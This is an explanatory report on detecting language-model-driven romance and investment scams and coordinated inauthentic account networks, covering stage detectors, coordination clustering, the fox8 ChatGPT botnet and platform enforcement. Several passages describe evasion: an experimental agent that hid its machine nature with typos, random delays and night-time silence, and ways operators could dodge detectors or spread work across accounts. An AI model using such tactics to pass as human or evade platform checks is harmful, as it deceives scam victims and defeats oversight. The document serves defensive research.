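The researchers began asking insiders about AI in late 2024. All 34 said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to polish drafts, translate, and write replies from a pasted chat history. Under 35% described pilots, such as one worker using a model to answer several victims at once. Nobody reported a model handling the whole rapport stage alone, which is consistent with Meta's August 2026 finding that scammers had not fully automated their work.

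Insiders said the main obstacle to using a language model was cost, because trafficked labour was cheaper. Chatterbox casts some doubt on this, since its language model cost about two dollars a day at peak usage, though people also supervised the conversations. A gang that already controls hundreds of workers may have little reason to change.

The same researchers ran a seven-day experiment on WhatsApp to test whether a language model could build rapport without human help. Volunteers believed they were getting to know two people, but one was a language-model agent. The other was a person with six hours of training in scammers' methods. Both followed an agenda drawn from scam playbooks, and on the seventh day each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

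Of the 22 volunteers who finished, only ten (46%) installed the agent's app and four (18%) installed the person's. They also reported more trust in the agent (p = 0.007). Because every volunteer was paired with both the agent and a person, the difference in installations is significant at the 5% level only if all four who installed the person's app also installed the agent's. The apps also differed (a productivity tool and a puzzle), and the human partners were not experienced scammers. The experiment is better evidence that a model can keep up a false identity for a week than that it outperforms a professional scammer.

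The agent's design would also defeat some simple tests of interaction dynamics, such as checks for strict alternation or round-the-clock activity. It split long replies into bursts, added typos, waited for random periods of several minutes and went offline at night. After a long silence, it could write first if another model predicted that the volunteer would welcome a message.

Some volunteers briefly suspected the agent, usually because it knew so much, but nearly all of them decided it was human. Once the researchers revealed that one partner was a machine, 20 of the 22 picked the right one, which the researchers attribute to hindsight. It is also easier to choose between two partners than to doubt the only one you have, and Tom has only one.

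Chatterbox was tested outside the laboratory, on real scammers who did not know they were writing to software. In most conversations the scammers asked questions to test whether the victim was real, and many conversations still went on for days. However, a person approved the first ten exchanges with each scammer and checked the conversation regularly afterwards.

Scammers' replies also show signs of automation. *ScamChatBot* (2024) describes a system that posed as people locked out of their accounts and wrote to scammers who offered account recovery. Of the 450 scammers who answered, 70 sent their first reply within a second. These were canned automatic replies, not conversation from a language model. A detector of machine-written text scored 128 of 156 scammers on email above 0.5, but only 1 of 154 on Instagram. This gap is weak evidence about who used a model, because formal support emails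 may resemble machine text whoever writes them.

### How stage detection works

A stage detector labels each message by its purpose, such as asking for personal details or offering an investment. It then compares the sequence of labels with sequences from known scams and from harmless chats, and raises an alarm when the evidence for a scam is strong enough.

If a step, given the steps before it, is four times as common in scams as in harmless chats, its occurrence multiplies the odds of fraud by four. The table applies invented ratios to Clara's four messages and to one she might send nine days later. It is based on the assumption that one in ten strangers who text a wrong number and keep chatting is a fraudster.

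| What Clara's message does | Stage | Ratio | Probability of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether Anna is free for dinner | Contact | – | 10% |
| Apologises and asks where Tom lives | Rapport | 3 | 25% |
| Mentions extra income from trading | Rapport | 10 | 77% |
| Offers to show him and suggests another app | Move to another app | 4 | 93% |
| Suggests that he try investing £50 | First small payment | 20 | 99.6% |

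The order matters because each ratio depends on what came before. People who meet on a dating site often move to another app, so that step alone is weak evidence of fraud, but it is stronger evidence straight after talk of trading profits. The result also depends on the starting probability. If only one such stranger in a hundred is a fraudster, the fourth message raises the probability of fraud to just 55%.

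An alarm set at 90% would go off after the fourth message, the last one sent on the first app. After the move, a detector on the second app would start with no history, and the messages it received would seem to be between two people who already know each other.

The labels also have to cover what the victim says. Spokoyny and colleagues note that many scammers never ask for money and instead entice the victim into asking to invest. *Fake it till you make it* (Asyalı et al., 2026) links such tactics to victims' wish for self-improvement.

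Real detectors learn the ratios, or something like them, from labelled examples. *PreScam* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract 11,573 multi-turn scams from 177,989 reports to the Better Business Bureau, a North American consumer organisation. The models also divided each scam into initial contact, engagement and termination (when the scammer tries to collect money or information), and labelled the scammer's psychological techniques, such as urgency.

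They then tested programs that judged, after each turn, whether the conversation was close to ending. The best, a version of the small language model BERT trained on these conversations, had an AUC of 0.834. A rule based only on the number of turns so far reached 0.776, so much of the signal was how long the chat had lasted. Large language models without this training scored between 0.63 and 0.70. The conversations were short because victims had summarised them, and a turn count may be less useful in a rambling chat that lasts for weeks.

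*Making Sense of Scams* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2026) compares the language of the two speakers in real scam dialogues. As a scam attempt approached, their vocabulary and grammar stayed about as similar as before, but what they said became less similar in meaning. One possible reason is that the scammer turns to money while the victim is still talking about their life. A detector could look for this pattern without a list of suspicious phrases, but the pattern would be a sign of an approaching scam, not of a machine, since a human scammer could produce it too.

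*An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (Adnan, Manjunath and Khare, 2026) describes a detector that keeps a running summary instead of rereading the whole chat. It first checks for a threat after three messages, then every five messages if it finds none and every two if the threat is high. It was 97.8% accurate on a test set of 278 conversations.

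*Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations* (2025) reports that detectors often miss conversations in which an attacker builds trust without yet asking for anything sensitive. Its own detector uses separate agents to analyse the victim's traits and the attacker's tactics. It outperformed existing detectors, but on conversations simulated by language models.

### Early warnings and correct warnings

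An alarm at the first friendly message would always be early and usually wrong. Research on child grooming has a score for this trade-off. An, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization*, use the latency-weighted F1. F1 combines precision (P), the share of alarms that are correct, with recall (R), the share of real cases caught:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

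The score multiplies F1 by a speed between 0 and 1. For an alarm at turn *l*, the speed is

1 − penalty = 2 − 2 / (1 + e^(−*p*(*l* − 1)))

where *p* sets how quickly waiting costs points. The calculation uses the median penalty over the correct alarms. If *p* is 0.055, an alarm at turn 21 has a speed of one half.

| Invented detector | Alarm at turn | Speed | Precision | Recall | F1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
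| Hasty | 11 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Patient | 21 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| Slow | 41 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.19 |

The detector that waits longer before raising an alarm scores higher, but the score is based on the number of turns since the chat began, not the number left before the harm. If the victim pays at turn 20, that detector's alarm comes too late to prevent the payment.

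Sun and colleagues instead measure how many turns before termination each program raises an alarm, with its threshold set to give 10% false positives. Grok 4.1 Fast warned earliest, 2.03 turns ahead, although it had the lowest AUC. BERT warned 1.50 turns ahead. Every conversation in their data is a scam, so a false positive is an alarm raised too early in a scam, and the 10% rate does not measure how many innocent chats the programs would flag.

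An and colleagues tested on 11,733 ordinary chats and 69 grooming conversations. They labelled each turn by stage, counting sexual talk and attempts to arrange a meeting as risky, but not the exchange of personal details. They trained a model with rewards for raising alarms early and on a risky turn. It scored 0.365, against 0.062 for an earlier detector, although it scored lower on speed (0.57 against 0.69).

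The gain came from fewer false alarms. The published precision and recall imply that the new model incorrectly flagged about 56 ordinary chats (0.5%), compared with about 250 (2.1%) for the earlier one. If one chat in a thousand involved grooming, even the lower rate would produce about five false alarms for every correct one. Real friendships might trigger more, because the ordinary chats averaged only 36 turns, compared with 2,050 for the grooming chats, and so gave the model few chances to raise a false alarm.

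The stages also do not follow a fixed order. *Characterizing Pedophile Conversations on the Internet using Online Grooming* (2012) found that offenders did not wait until the end of grooming to suggest meeting. A detector that expects this suggestion to come last could miss an early one. The victims in those chats were adults posing as children to catch offenders, so their messages may not be typical.

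A later chance to intervene comes when a bank calls a customer about a suspicious payment. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (Ma, Yanai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system trained on 102,054 scam reports and then on customer-service conversations. It updates its judgement after each turn and holds back while the conversation is still routine. It was 84% accurate at identifying which of six broad tactics the scammer had used. However, the bank hears only the victim's description, so the system can't use the timing or turn structure of the scam chat.

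### Telling a scripted worker from a machine

Detectors that look for an escalation script would correctly flag a trafficked worker who pastes messages from a playbook, because the script is evidence of fraud, not of a machine. Identical messages in many chats don't settle who is writing either, since a program and a shared playbook can both produce them. A change of style or rhythm doesn't always mark a switch between person and machine, because one conversation can pass between several scammers, according to *Anansi* (2026), which describes a system that engages job scammers automatically.

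Better evidence of a machine would be the same sequence running in many chats at once, at a pace too fast for the people behind the accounts. As with the capacity argument above, the relevant measure is how much new text an account produces and how quickly. The number of chats alone is not enough, since workers in scam compounds already manage dozens each.

To recognise an impossible pace, analysts need to know how quickly scammers normally reply. In *Send to which account?* (2025), an evaluation of a system that wastes scammers' time, scammers' median reply time in successful engagements was 2.4 hours and the mean was 20.4 hours. The mean is 8.5 times the median, compared with 1.4 times in an exponential distribution, so these replies have the heavy tail that Barabási found in email. In *ScamChatBot*, the median first reply took 1 hour 48 minutes, but a tenth of scammers took more than nine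 days. The median was 33 minutes by email and more than two days on X.

Scammers also sent Chatterbox about two messages for each one they received, so their turns did not strictly alternate. The system may have caused part of that imbalance, because it collected messages at intervals and could answer several at once.

Evidence on working hours is less clear. Spokoyny and colleagues found little activity in the early morning and a peak between 14:00 and 18:00, but do not state the time zone. Their invented victims kept ordinary sleeping hours, so scammers replying to them may have followed the same schedule. The study's weekday counts total at least 32,500 messages, more than the 21,096 that scammers sent in the main dataset, so the charts must include other messages. In *ScamChatBot*, scammers on Instagram were least active on Saturdays, while those using email were busier at weekends, so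 a detector could not assume one standard working week.

Reply times of several hours could come from a worker with too many chats or from a program set to wait. A platform could tell the two apart by checking whether an account's replies slow down when many victims write at once. If forty victims write in the same ten minutes, a worker has to leave some of them waiting, whereas software can answer each one as quickly as it would at a quiet time. The studies that engaged scammers lack the data for this check because each recorded only its own conversations. To imitate a busy worker, an operator would have to make the delay in each chat depend on activity in all the others.

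## Data from removed accounts: coordination across accounts

It's impossible to tell from the log of one conversation whether the same operator is running many others. Platforms can check because they hold every account's records, but outside researchers usually can't unless a platform removes a network of accounts and publishes what they posted.

### Coordinated inauthentic behaviour

Facebook began using the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" for some of its removals in 2018. In *More Information About Last Week's Takedowns*, Gleicher (2018), then the company's head of cybersecurity policy, defined it as people or organisations working together to create networks of accounts and pages that mislead others about who they are or what they are doing.

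The rule applies to conduct rather than opinions. In *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms*, Gleicher (2019) explained that most of what these campaigns post isn't provably false and would be acceptable if real supporters posted it. When fake accounts are central to a domestic campaign, the company also removes the real accounts directly involved, so an account in a removed network may belong to a real person who typed every post.

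Meta's definition has also changed. Its current policy, *Inauthentic Behavior*, requires that false identities be central to the operation and that operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. An earlier version also required that operators mainly seek to manipulate public debate. Counts of removed networks from different years may therefore cover different kinds of operations.

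### Why researchers study removed accounts

Removed accounts give researchers ground truth they could not produce themselves, because a company that removes a network can check its devices, network addresses and registration records as well as its posts. In October 2018 Twitter published more than ten million tweets from accounts it had traced to Iran and to Russia's Internet Research Agency, which ran fake American personas. Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes an archive that gives vetted researchers the formerly public posts of networks Meta has removed.

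These collections contain only operations that got caught, and the companies rarely publish the evidence that exposed them. If a company found a network because its accounts posted in unison, a researcher who tests a detector of unison posting on that network will overestimate how well the detector works. The collections also lack ordinary users, so researchers have to choose a comparison group, and a detector can look good simply because that group discusses other subjects or lives in another country.

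### From shared actions to clusters

Most methods for finding coordination start from a record of who acted on what, and when. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, built a system of this kind called SynchroTrap, which ran at Facebook and Instagram for more than ten months. It worked in five steps:

1. It recorded each action as an account, a time and an object. The object could be a target, such as a page the account liked, or a resource, such as the network address it used.
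2. It counted two accounts' actions as a match if they involved the same object within a set time, such as an hour.
3. It scored each pair of accounts by Jaccard similarity, the number of matched actions divided by the number of distinct actions. If one account follows 30 people in a week, another follows 25, and 20 of these actions match, the score is 20 / (30 + 25 − 20) = 0.57.
4. It discarded pairs below a threshold.
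5. It treated the remaining pairs as links in a network and grouped all accounts that were connected, directly or through others.

The last step can put two accounts with nothing in common in the same cluster, because each resembles a third. Cao and colleagues kept only clusters of more than 200 accounts, because they had found that nearly all accounts in clusters that large were malicious.

Fake accounts are likely to act together because their operators have limited money and time. An operator runs many accounts from a few machines, and customers order a certain number of likes by a certain day.

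In private chats, it matters whether the shared object is a target or a resource such as a device. Clara and the fourteen other accounts on her phone write to different strangers, so a search for shared targets would find nothing. A search for shared devices would link all fifteen accounts, but only the platform can run it.

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, generalized the approach to any trace that accounts share. They first dropped accounts with too little activity to judge. For retweets and posting times, they also gave less weight to items that many accounts share, since retweeting the same celebrity is weak evidence of coordination. They tested the method on five kinds of Twitter data.

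| Shared trace | Rule for linking two accounts | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Usernames | Both accounts had used the same name | 7,879 accounts, including six that swapped names for and against Donald Trump |
| Images about the Hong Kong protests | Top 1% of pairs by similarity | 315 accounts in three clusters, one for the protests and two against |
| Hashtags around the 2018 US midterm elections | Same hashtags in the same order on one day | 1,809 accounts |
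| Retweets about the White Helmets, Syrian rescue volunteers | Top 0.5% of pairs | Separate groups for and against |
| Posting times in tweets about cryptocurrencies | Top 0.5% of pairs, by matching half-hour periods | Groups promoting a coin, among many spam accounts |

Keeping a fixed share of pairs, such as the top 0.5%, links some accounts even when nobody is coordinating, so someone still has to look at what the linked accounts are doing. Pacheco and colleagues recommend this check and left a formal test against chance to future work.

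### How much agreement chance can produce

Suppose an analyst watches 10,000 posts and finds two accounts that have each replied to 50 of them. If both picked posts at random, they would share 50 × 50 / 10,000 = 0.25 targets on average, and the probability of sharing eight or more would be about 1 in 10 billion. Eight shared targets would be strong evidence against chance if the analyst had compared only those two accounts. But 100,000 accounts form about 5 billion pairs. If every account replied to 50 posts at random, the analyst should expect 0.5 pairs with eight or more shared targets on average, and there would be a 39% chance of at least one.

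| Shared targets | Probability for one pair | Pairs expected among 100,000 unrelated accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 5 in a million | 23,000 |
| 6 or more | 1.5 in 10 million | 770 |
| 7 or more | 4 in a billion | 21 |
| 8 or more | 1 in 10 billion | 0.5 |
| 9 or more | 2 in a trillion | 0.01 |

Groups of three or more linked accounts are much stronger evidence of coordination than linked pairs. With a threshold of seven, chance produces about 21 linked pairs, but the probability that any account links to two others is only about 1%. An analyst who ignores isolated pairs can therefore use a lower threshold and catch more real networks.

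All these figures assume that people choose posts at random, which they don't. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 posts are very popular and each account sends half of its 50 replies to them. Two unrelated accounts then share an average of 25 × 25 / 100 = 6.25 popular posts and about 0.06 unpopular ones. About a quarter of all pairs would share eight or more posts. Popularity therefore weakens the test far more than the number of pairs does, which is why Pacheco and colleagues discount popular items.

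Requiring the replies to be close in time helps less when a discussion is concentrated in a short period. If replies to a post were spread evenly over a day, two of them would fall within five minutes of each other 0.7% of the time, and the 6.3 shared posts would yield 0.04 matches per pair. If all the replies arrived in the first hour, the chance would be 16%, giving about one match. Real discussions fall between these cases, and breaking news is close to the second.

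The safest comparison is with shuffled versions of the same data. An analyst can shuffle which account replied to which post, keeping the number of replies per account and per post the same, and count how many pairs of accounts still match. Repeating this many times shows how many matches popularity alone would produce. To allow for time of day, the analyst has to shuffle only among replies made in the same period.

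### Published error rates

In August 2013, SynchroTrap flagged more than two million accounts in 1,156 clusters. Facebook's security staff checked random samples of them and confirmed 99.0% of those flagged for liking pages, 99.7% of those flagged for following people on Instagram, and all of those flagged for photo uploads, logins and app installations. Facebook's other systems had missed about 1.9 million of the accounts.

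These figures measure how many flags were correct, not how many malicious accounts the system missed. The system would have missed a campaign of 150 accounts, no matter how closely the accounts matched.

Cao and colleagues also tried to prove that the system limits attackers who spread out their actions, even if they have unlimited accounts. The proof bounds the number of accounts that can act on one object without detection. If the period has *w* time windows, the bound is the number of ways to choose half of them. For a week of one-hour windows, *w* is 168 and the bound is about 2 × 10⁴⁹ accounts, which is too high to limit any attacker. Any practical limit comes from the cost of accounts and machines.

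Pacheco and colleagues checked samples of accounts by hand. For the Hong Kong images, raising the minimum number of images per account made the flags more reliable. For retweets, nearly all flags were correct whatever the minimum. For cryptocurrency, few flags were correct, because many clusters consisted of spammers advertising something else. Those accounts were coordinated too, so whether a flag counts as correct depends on what the analyst wanted to find.

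Luceri and colleagues (2024), in *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, tested such networks on 49 million tweets from six countries, including operations that Twitter had identified. Keeping the best-connected accounts worked better than the usual approach of keeping only the strongest links, which did not work consistently across campaigns. The improvement was especially clear when they combined several kinds of shared action. A classifier they trained on the combined network had a precision above 95%.

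That figure would be lower wherever operators are rarer than in the test data. *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild* (2024) points out that in practice coordinated accounts write a very small share of the messages on a topic, and that several campaigns of unknown size may overlap. Most earlier methods assumed a single campaign that wrote a much larger share.

Other methods narrow the search before judging accounts. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) describes an earlier White Helmets study that linked accounts only if they had retweeted the same post within 10 seconds of its appearance. *Coordinated Reply Attacks in Influence Operations* (Pote and colleagues, 2025) used one classifier to detect tweets targeted by coordinated replies (AUC 0.88) and another to detect whether each account replying to a targeted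 tweet was part of the attack (AUC 0.97). The second figure applies to tweets already known to be targets, so in practice the first classifier's mistakes would also affect the results.

### The fox8 botnet

Before language models, copied text was the easiest sign of coordination to spot. Pacheco and colleagues expected this sign to disappear, and looked at hashtag order because an operator who paraphrases every message still wants it to reach the same audience. A language model can easily vary an account's wording, but the operator still has to choose targets, send messages at some time and connect from somewhere.

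Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, found a 2023 Twitter botnet because its careless operator let it tweet ChatGPT's stock refusals. They searched for the phrase "as an ai language model" in tweets from October 2022 to April 2023 and found 9,112 accounts. They read 100 of them and judged that 76 were probably people quoting ChatGPT. Several of the rest linked to the same three dubious news sites, including fox8.news. Of all the accounts, 1,140 had linked to at least one of these sites.

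Individually, the accounts looked ordinary. Most were over seven years old, they averaged 74 followers and 150 tweets, and they mixed original posts with replies and retweets. Botometer, which scores accounts one at a time, missed nearly all of them.

Text detectors did no better. GPTZero gave scores near zero even to the tweets that contained ChatGPT's refusals. A detector from OpenAI had more success when Yang and Menczer averaged its scores over each account's tweets, reaching an F1 score of 0.84 on a set with equal numbers of bots and people. But the cutoff behind that score also flagged 815 of 1,986 randomly chosen Twitter accounts, or 41%. Yang and Menczer inspected the 250 with the highest scores and found only a few that looked suspicious. Very short tweets caused many of the errors, since "thank you" and "amen" each scored as more machine-like than the average bot.

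The links between the accounts were much more revealing. On average, each bot followed 13.4 others in the botnet and had 13.7 followers among them, with standard deviations of 5.8 and 5.2. Human follower counts vary far more, and most people have few followers. The probability that a given bot had replied to any particular other bot was 0.2%, compared with 0.016% among the other accounts that had posted the phrase.

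Yang and Menczer conclude that coordination patterns can expose a botnet like fox8, but they did not test whether a search for coordination on Twitter would find it. They picked the accounts because of the shared websites, so the follow network counts as a separate finding but the shared websites do not. Only about 3% of each bot's tweets, or four or five per account, linked to the three sites, so a method based on shared links might have dropped many of the bots for lack of data. Looking for refusals in tweets would not help today against an operator who filters out a few phrases or uses a model that doesn't refuse.

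### AI-written micro-campaigns

Text detectors may still be useful if an analyst applies them to groups of messages. In *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, Grimme (2026) looked for micro-campaigns, which are small bursts of machine-written messages within a larger discussion. Grimme inserted messages written by GPT into real social media streams and compared several detectors, of which RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, performed best. Grimme then combined the detector's results by time, user and topic, and this recovered the planted campaigns.

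An invented example shows why combining verdicts helps. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of human messages, and an analyst looks at 40 messages on one topic from one hour. If people wrote them all, the detector should flag about two. The chance that it flags 12 or more is about 4 in 10 million if its mistakes are independent. An analyst who checks a million such combinations of topic and hour would still expect about 0.4 false alarms on average.

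The detector's mistakes may not be independent, however. Messages on one topic share vocabulary, so a detector that misjudges one slogan will misjudge everyone who repeats it. Many people also use language models to polish their own posts, so a topic popular with them would look like a campaign.

In Grimme's data on the 2024 US presidential election, AI-written content and coordinated activity both increased. Grimme knew which messages were artificial in the planted campaigns, but the election data had no such labels. Some of the increase may come from ordinary users who had started to write with AI. More bursts from the same few accounts, or from accounts that keep appearing together, would be stronger evidence of campaigns.

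### Groups of cooperating AI agents

The networks that platforms now remove use AI for much of their content, but people still appear to direct them. Meta's first report of 2026 describes an Iranian network of 294 Instagram and 8 Facebook accounts. A few "creator" accounts had detailed life stories and AI-generated portraits, and a larger group of "amplifiers" liked, shared and commented on their posts. Although the operators used clean devices and hid their network addresses, Meta connected the accounts by combining traces of their infrastructure with patterns in their behaviour.

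A second network, which Meta attributes to the Pakistani military's public relations wing, used language models to write posts and comments in English and Urdu. It had 37 accounts on Facebook and Instagram, far below SynchroTrap's minimum of 200. Meta began investigating the network after a tip from another company.

The next step would be agents that decide among themselves what to do, as *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* warns. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025) gives some idea of how such a group might behave. It simulated a social network in which agents with a shared propaganda goal operated alongside agents that represented ordinary users. Telling the propaganda agents which others were on their side produced nearly as much coordination as letting them discuss and vote on a plan. They needed no central script, so a defender could not detect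 them by looking for one.

In the same experiment, better organised agents formed denser networks, replied to one another more and shared material at more closely matched times. Similarity networks detect these patterns, which gives defenders some hope.

An operator could instruct agents to avoid these patterns, but a campaign that wants to make posts look popular has to send many accounts to the same posts. If an operator wants 20 comments on each of 200 posts and has 100 accounts, each account comments on 40 posts, and any two accounts share 7.7 of them on average. Two accounts that each chose 40 posts at random from the 10,000 an analyst watches would share only 0.16 on average. With 1,000 accounts, each comments on only four of the 200 posts, and the average overlap falls about a hundredfold, to 0.08. Four comments is also below the minimum activity that Pacheco and colleagues required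 in any of their tests.

Language models make those extra accounts easier to run, since software can give each one a personality and unrelated things to talk about, but they don't supply phone numbers, devices or network addresses. An operator who spreads the work across more accounts is therefore harder for outside researchers to find, but has more registrations to hide from the platform. Outsiders can instead examine posts rather than pairs of accounts, as Pote and colleagues did. A post with twenty comments from accounts that have never commented on anything similar would be odd even if no two of those accounts had appeared together before.

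### Fans, activists and newsrooms

Many honest people coordinate. Fans agree to post a hashtag at the same minute, newspapers in one chain publish the same story at the same time, and the share button on a news site gives everyone who presses it the same text. Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* quotes Shannon McGregor, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, who points out that political campaigns routinely enlist supporters to post together.

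The largest hashtag cluster that Pacheco and colleagues found on one day consisted of 404 accounts that had posted through Backfire Trump, an app that tweeted at the president whenever someone died from gun violence. The accounts' owners had apparently chosen to use the app, which was open about its purpose. A smaller cluster consisted of two accounts sharing a list of candidates endorsed by an animal welfare group.

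Facebook replied that its definition requires fake accounts, so openly organised supporters don't break the rule. This is a good answer for a company that can check who owns an account, but it doesn't help an outside researcher, who sees only that the accounts match. Gleicher (2020), in Facebook's *Inauthentic Behavior Report*, also acknowledged grey areas between acceptable and deceptive conduct.

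Another reply is that paid participants behave differently from volunteers. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* found very similar patterns in campaigns from many countries and periods. It argues that people hired to fake a movement don't care about the cause, so they put little effort into making their accounts distinct. Language models weaken this argument because they make it easy to vary what accounts post. Similarity was never a clean test for paid participants either, since the users of Backfire Trump cared about gun deaths and still posted identical hashtags.

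The most useful reply is to choose traces with few innocent explanations. Enthusiasm can explain why a thousand people retweet the same speech, but not why six accounts take turns using the names of rival political groups. Fans also have no reason to hide that they are fans. Accounts that claim to be strangers in different cities but log in from one phone have misled people about who they are, whatever they post.

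### Coordination without machines

None of this shows that software wrote the messages. Pacheco and colleagues compared the Botometer scores of accounts their method flagged with those of other accounts in three of their datasets. Flagged accounts were more likely to have high scores, but in two of the datasets most of them scored as human. Some of these may have been bots, since Botometer makes many mistakes, as the fox8 accounts showed. Still, paid workers with a list of targets would produce the same network as a program. The four Moltbook accounts that wrote a third of the comments in Li's data were identifiable by their speed, which a network of shared targets doesn't measure.

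An account's owner and an attacker's software can also use the same account. Facebook's security staff investigated how attackers had obtained the accounts that SynchroTrap caught installing rogue apps. They found that 28.6% were fakes, malware had taken over 42.9%, and attackers had tricked the owners of another 21.4% into giving up access. Most of the accounts therefore belonged to real people, who may have kept using them. So Cao and colleagues cancelled only the actions that matched those of other accounts in the cluster, which left the owners' own likes and posts in place.

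## Platform enforcement and how operators adapt

Platforms have to act on accounts that are still in use, so their mistakes lock real people out, and operators learn something about the platforms' detection methods from each ban. In 2026, X, Reddit and Meta, which owns WhatsApp, published figures on the accounts they had removed and a little about the signals they use.

### WhatsApp's checks on account behaviour

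WhatsApp can't read its users' messages, so it judges accounts by what they do. WhatsApp's *Stopping Abuse* (2019) describes automated checks when an account registers, while it sends messages, and after other users report or block it.

When an account registers, WhatsApp checks its phone number, network address and mobile carrier. The account starts with a bad reputation if abusers recently used the same network or a similar number. Once the account is active, WhatsApp measures how fast it acts. Sending 100 messages in 15 seconds brings an automatic ban, according to WhatsApp, though The Next Web reported the time as 10 seconds.

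Many cases are less clear. A new account that writes to dozens of people who don't have its number may belong to a spammer or to someone telling friends about a new phone. In such cases, WhatsApp considers how suspicious the registration looked.

Clara's accounts would probably pass the speed check, since each writes to only about four strangers a minute. But all fifteen share one phone and presumably one network, so a ban on one could count against the rest.

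WhatsApp trains its models on accounts it has already banned. If it once caught a type of spammer after 50 messages, it can catch similar accounts sooner. This works against operators who reuse their methods, but the models have no examples of a method that has never led to a ban. Wrongful bans also enter the training data as examples of abuse unless someone corrects them.

User reports can mislead too, because a group can agree to report someone it wants to silence. WhatsApp therefore has more confidence in a report about the first message from an unknown number. If the reported person did not write first, WhatsApp checks whether the reporters were acting together.

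In early 2019, WhatsApp was banning over two million accounts a month, equivalent to 0.13% of its 1.5 billion monthly users. More than 75% of the banned accounts had no recent user report. According to Sakshi Post's *WhatsApp's Big Crackdown! Over 44 Lakh Indian Accounts Banned* (2026), it banned 4,429,500 accounts in India alone in October 2026, but only 24% of them before any user had reported them. The two shares aren't directly comparable, because an account may have old reports but no recent ones, and India may not be typical. Operators may also have learned to send messages slowly enough that a recipient's complaint is often the first sign of abuse.

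The Indian figures give limited evidence about mistaken bans. WhatsApp received 15,328 appeals against bans that month, about one for every 289 accounts it banned. It acted on only 571 of all 34,306 complaints, and those actions included banning accounts as well as restoring them, so at most 571 people got an account back this way. This isn't a false positive rate, because a wrongly banned person may give up or get a new number, and a spammer may appeal. The only outside check in the figures is India's Grievance Appellate Committee, which hears appeals against platforms' decisions. It sent WhatsApp 55 orders, and WhatsApp complied with all of them.

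WhatsApp sometimes wrongly locks many accounts at once. In August 2026, people in India and elsewhere lost access to their accounts and saw a notice that the company was checking their activity and device information. Ammon News' *WhatsApp says it is fixing an issue that disabled several accounts* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying, "Sometimes we get this wrong." The company restored the accounts but did not say what had triggered the reviews, according to Hindustan Times' *WhatsApp reacts as multiple accounts, including in India, put under review* (2026). WhatsApp has more than three billion users, so wrongly locking 0.01% of them would affect more than 300,000 people.

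### X's rules and removals in 2026

In February 2026 Nikita Bier, X's head of product, warned that if "a human is not tapping on the screen", X would probably suspend the account and all associated accounts, even if the user was only experimenting. Social Media Today reports that Bier advised anyone with a legitimate AI agent to wait or to use X's official programming interface (API), which lets software post directly.

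The rule concerns how a message is sent, regardless of whether it deceives anyone, so it covers a harmless automated experiment but not a person who pastes a chatbot's replies and taps the button to send them. Social Media Today gives no details of how X detects tapping. Pointer movements and key presses are likely signals, but software can imitate both.

On 23 February X also restricted its API so that software can reply to a post only if the post's author has mentioned or quoted the software's account. Cubbins, a reporter for the technology site PiunikaWeb, notes that the limit exempts large business customers and public-utility apps, and still allows automated posts other than replies. The limit requires no detection, because the API rejects uninvited replies however human they sound.

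Cubbins predicted that scripts posting instant AI replies under popular posts would now "completely fail". But The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026) reported in July that X had removed 42,000 chatbot accounts in a crackdown on automated replies. The accounts' operators may have had an exempt plan, but they more likely bypassed the API, for instance by using software to control the website as a user would.

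Bier said that most of these accounts posted generic commentary about AI to attract paid promotion deals from AI companies. Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* also quotes Bier on a spammer who had changed methods 40 times in six months, or about every four and a half days, as X blocked each one. Bier said X responded in 12 to 18 hours, compared with months at the old Twitter. If X had blocked every method that quickly, the spammer would have had a working one only 11% to 16% of the time, and evidently still found it worthwhile.

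In August X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, which it called a bot farm. Only 200 of them had posted in a way that X said could manipulate the debate about American AI and energy policy. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* notes that X did not say who ran the accounts, what tied them to China, how many people they reached or what the rest were doing. The other accounts may have been kept idle for later use, or they may have belonged to unrelated customers of one supplier.

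### What a count of removals can show

Removal figures measure enforcement, not how many bots there are. In a transparency report for Europe, Meta (2026) states that it acted on 692 million fake Facebook accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth, an increase of 59%. Over the same period, its estimate of the fake share of daily users rose from 4% to 5%. Enforcement and the number of fake accounts seem to have grown together, though both figures are Meta's own.

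The number of removals also depends on how often operators try again. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) reports that Reddit removes about 100,000 accounts a day, often before users see them. One persistent script that registers a new account after every ban could account for thousands of these removals. PPC Land (2026) gives a later figure from Reddit, which says it blocks 23 million spam views a day. Blocked views are closer to what users care about, but without the number of spam views that got through, the figure doesn't show what share Reddit stops.

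Accounts that platforms remove are not necessarily run by machines. The BBC's *WhatsApp deletes over 6.8m accounts linked to scams, Meta says* covers removals in the first half of 2025. Meta linked many of the accounts to scam centres in South East Asia, so people were probably typing many of the messages.

In 2026, Meta disabled about 575,000 Facebook accounts, most of them created in Pakistan, before they had been put to use. A script had registered them in bursts, and the operator had left them idle, probably so that they would look old and legitimate later. With almost no behaviour to judge, Meta found them partly from signals at registration and partly from their names, which looked computer-generated and combined Hindi words in ways a native speaker would hardly choose.

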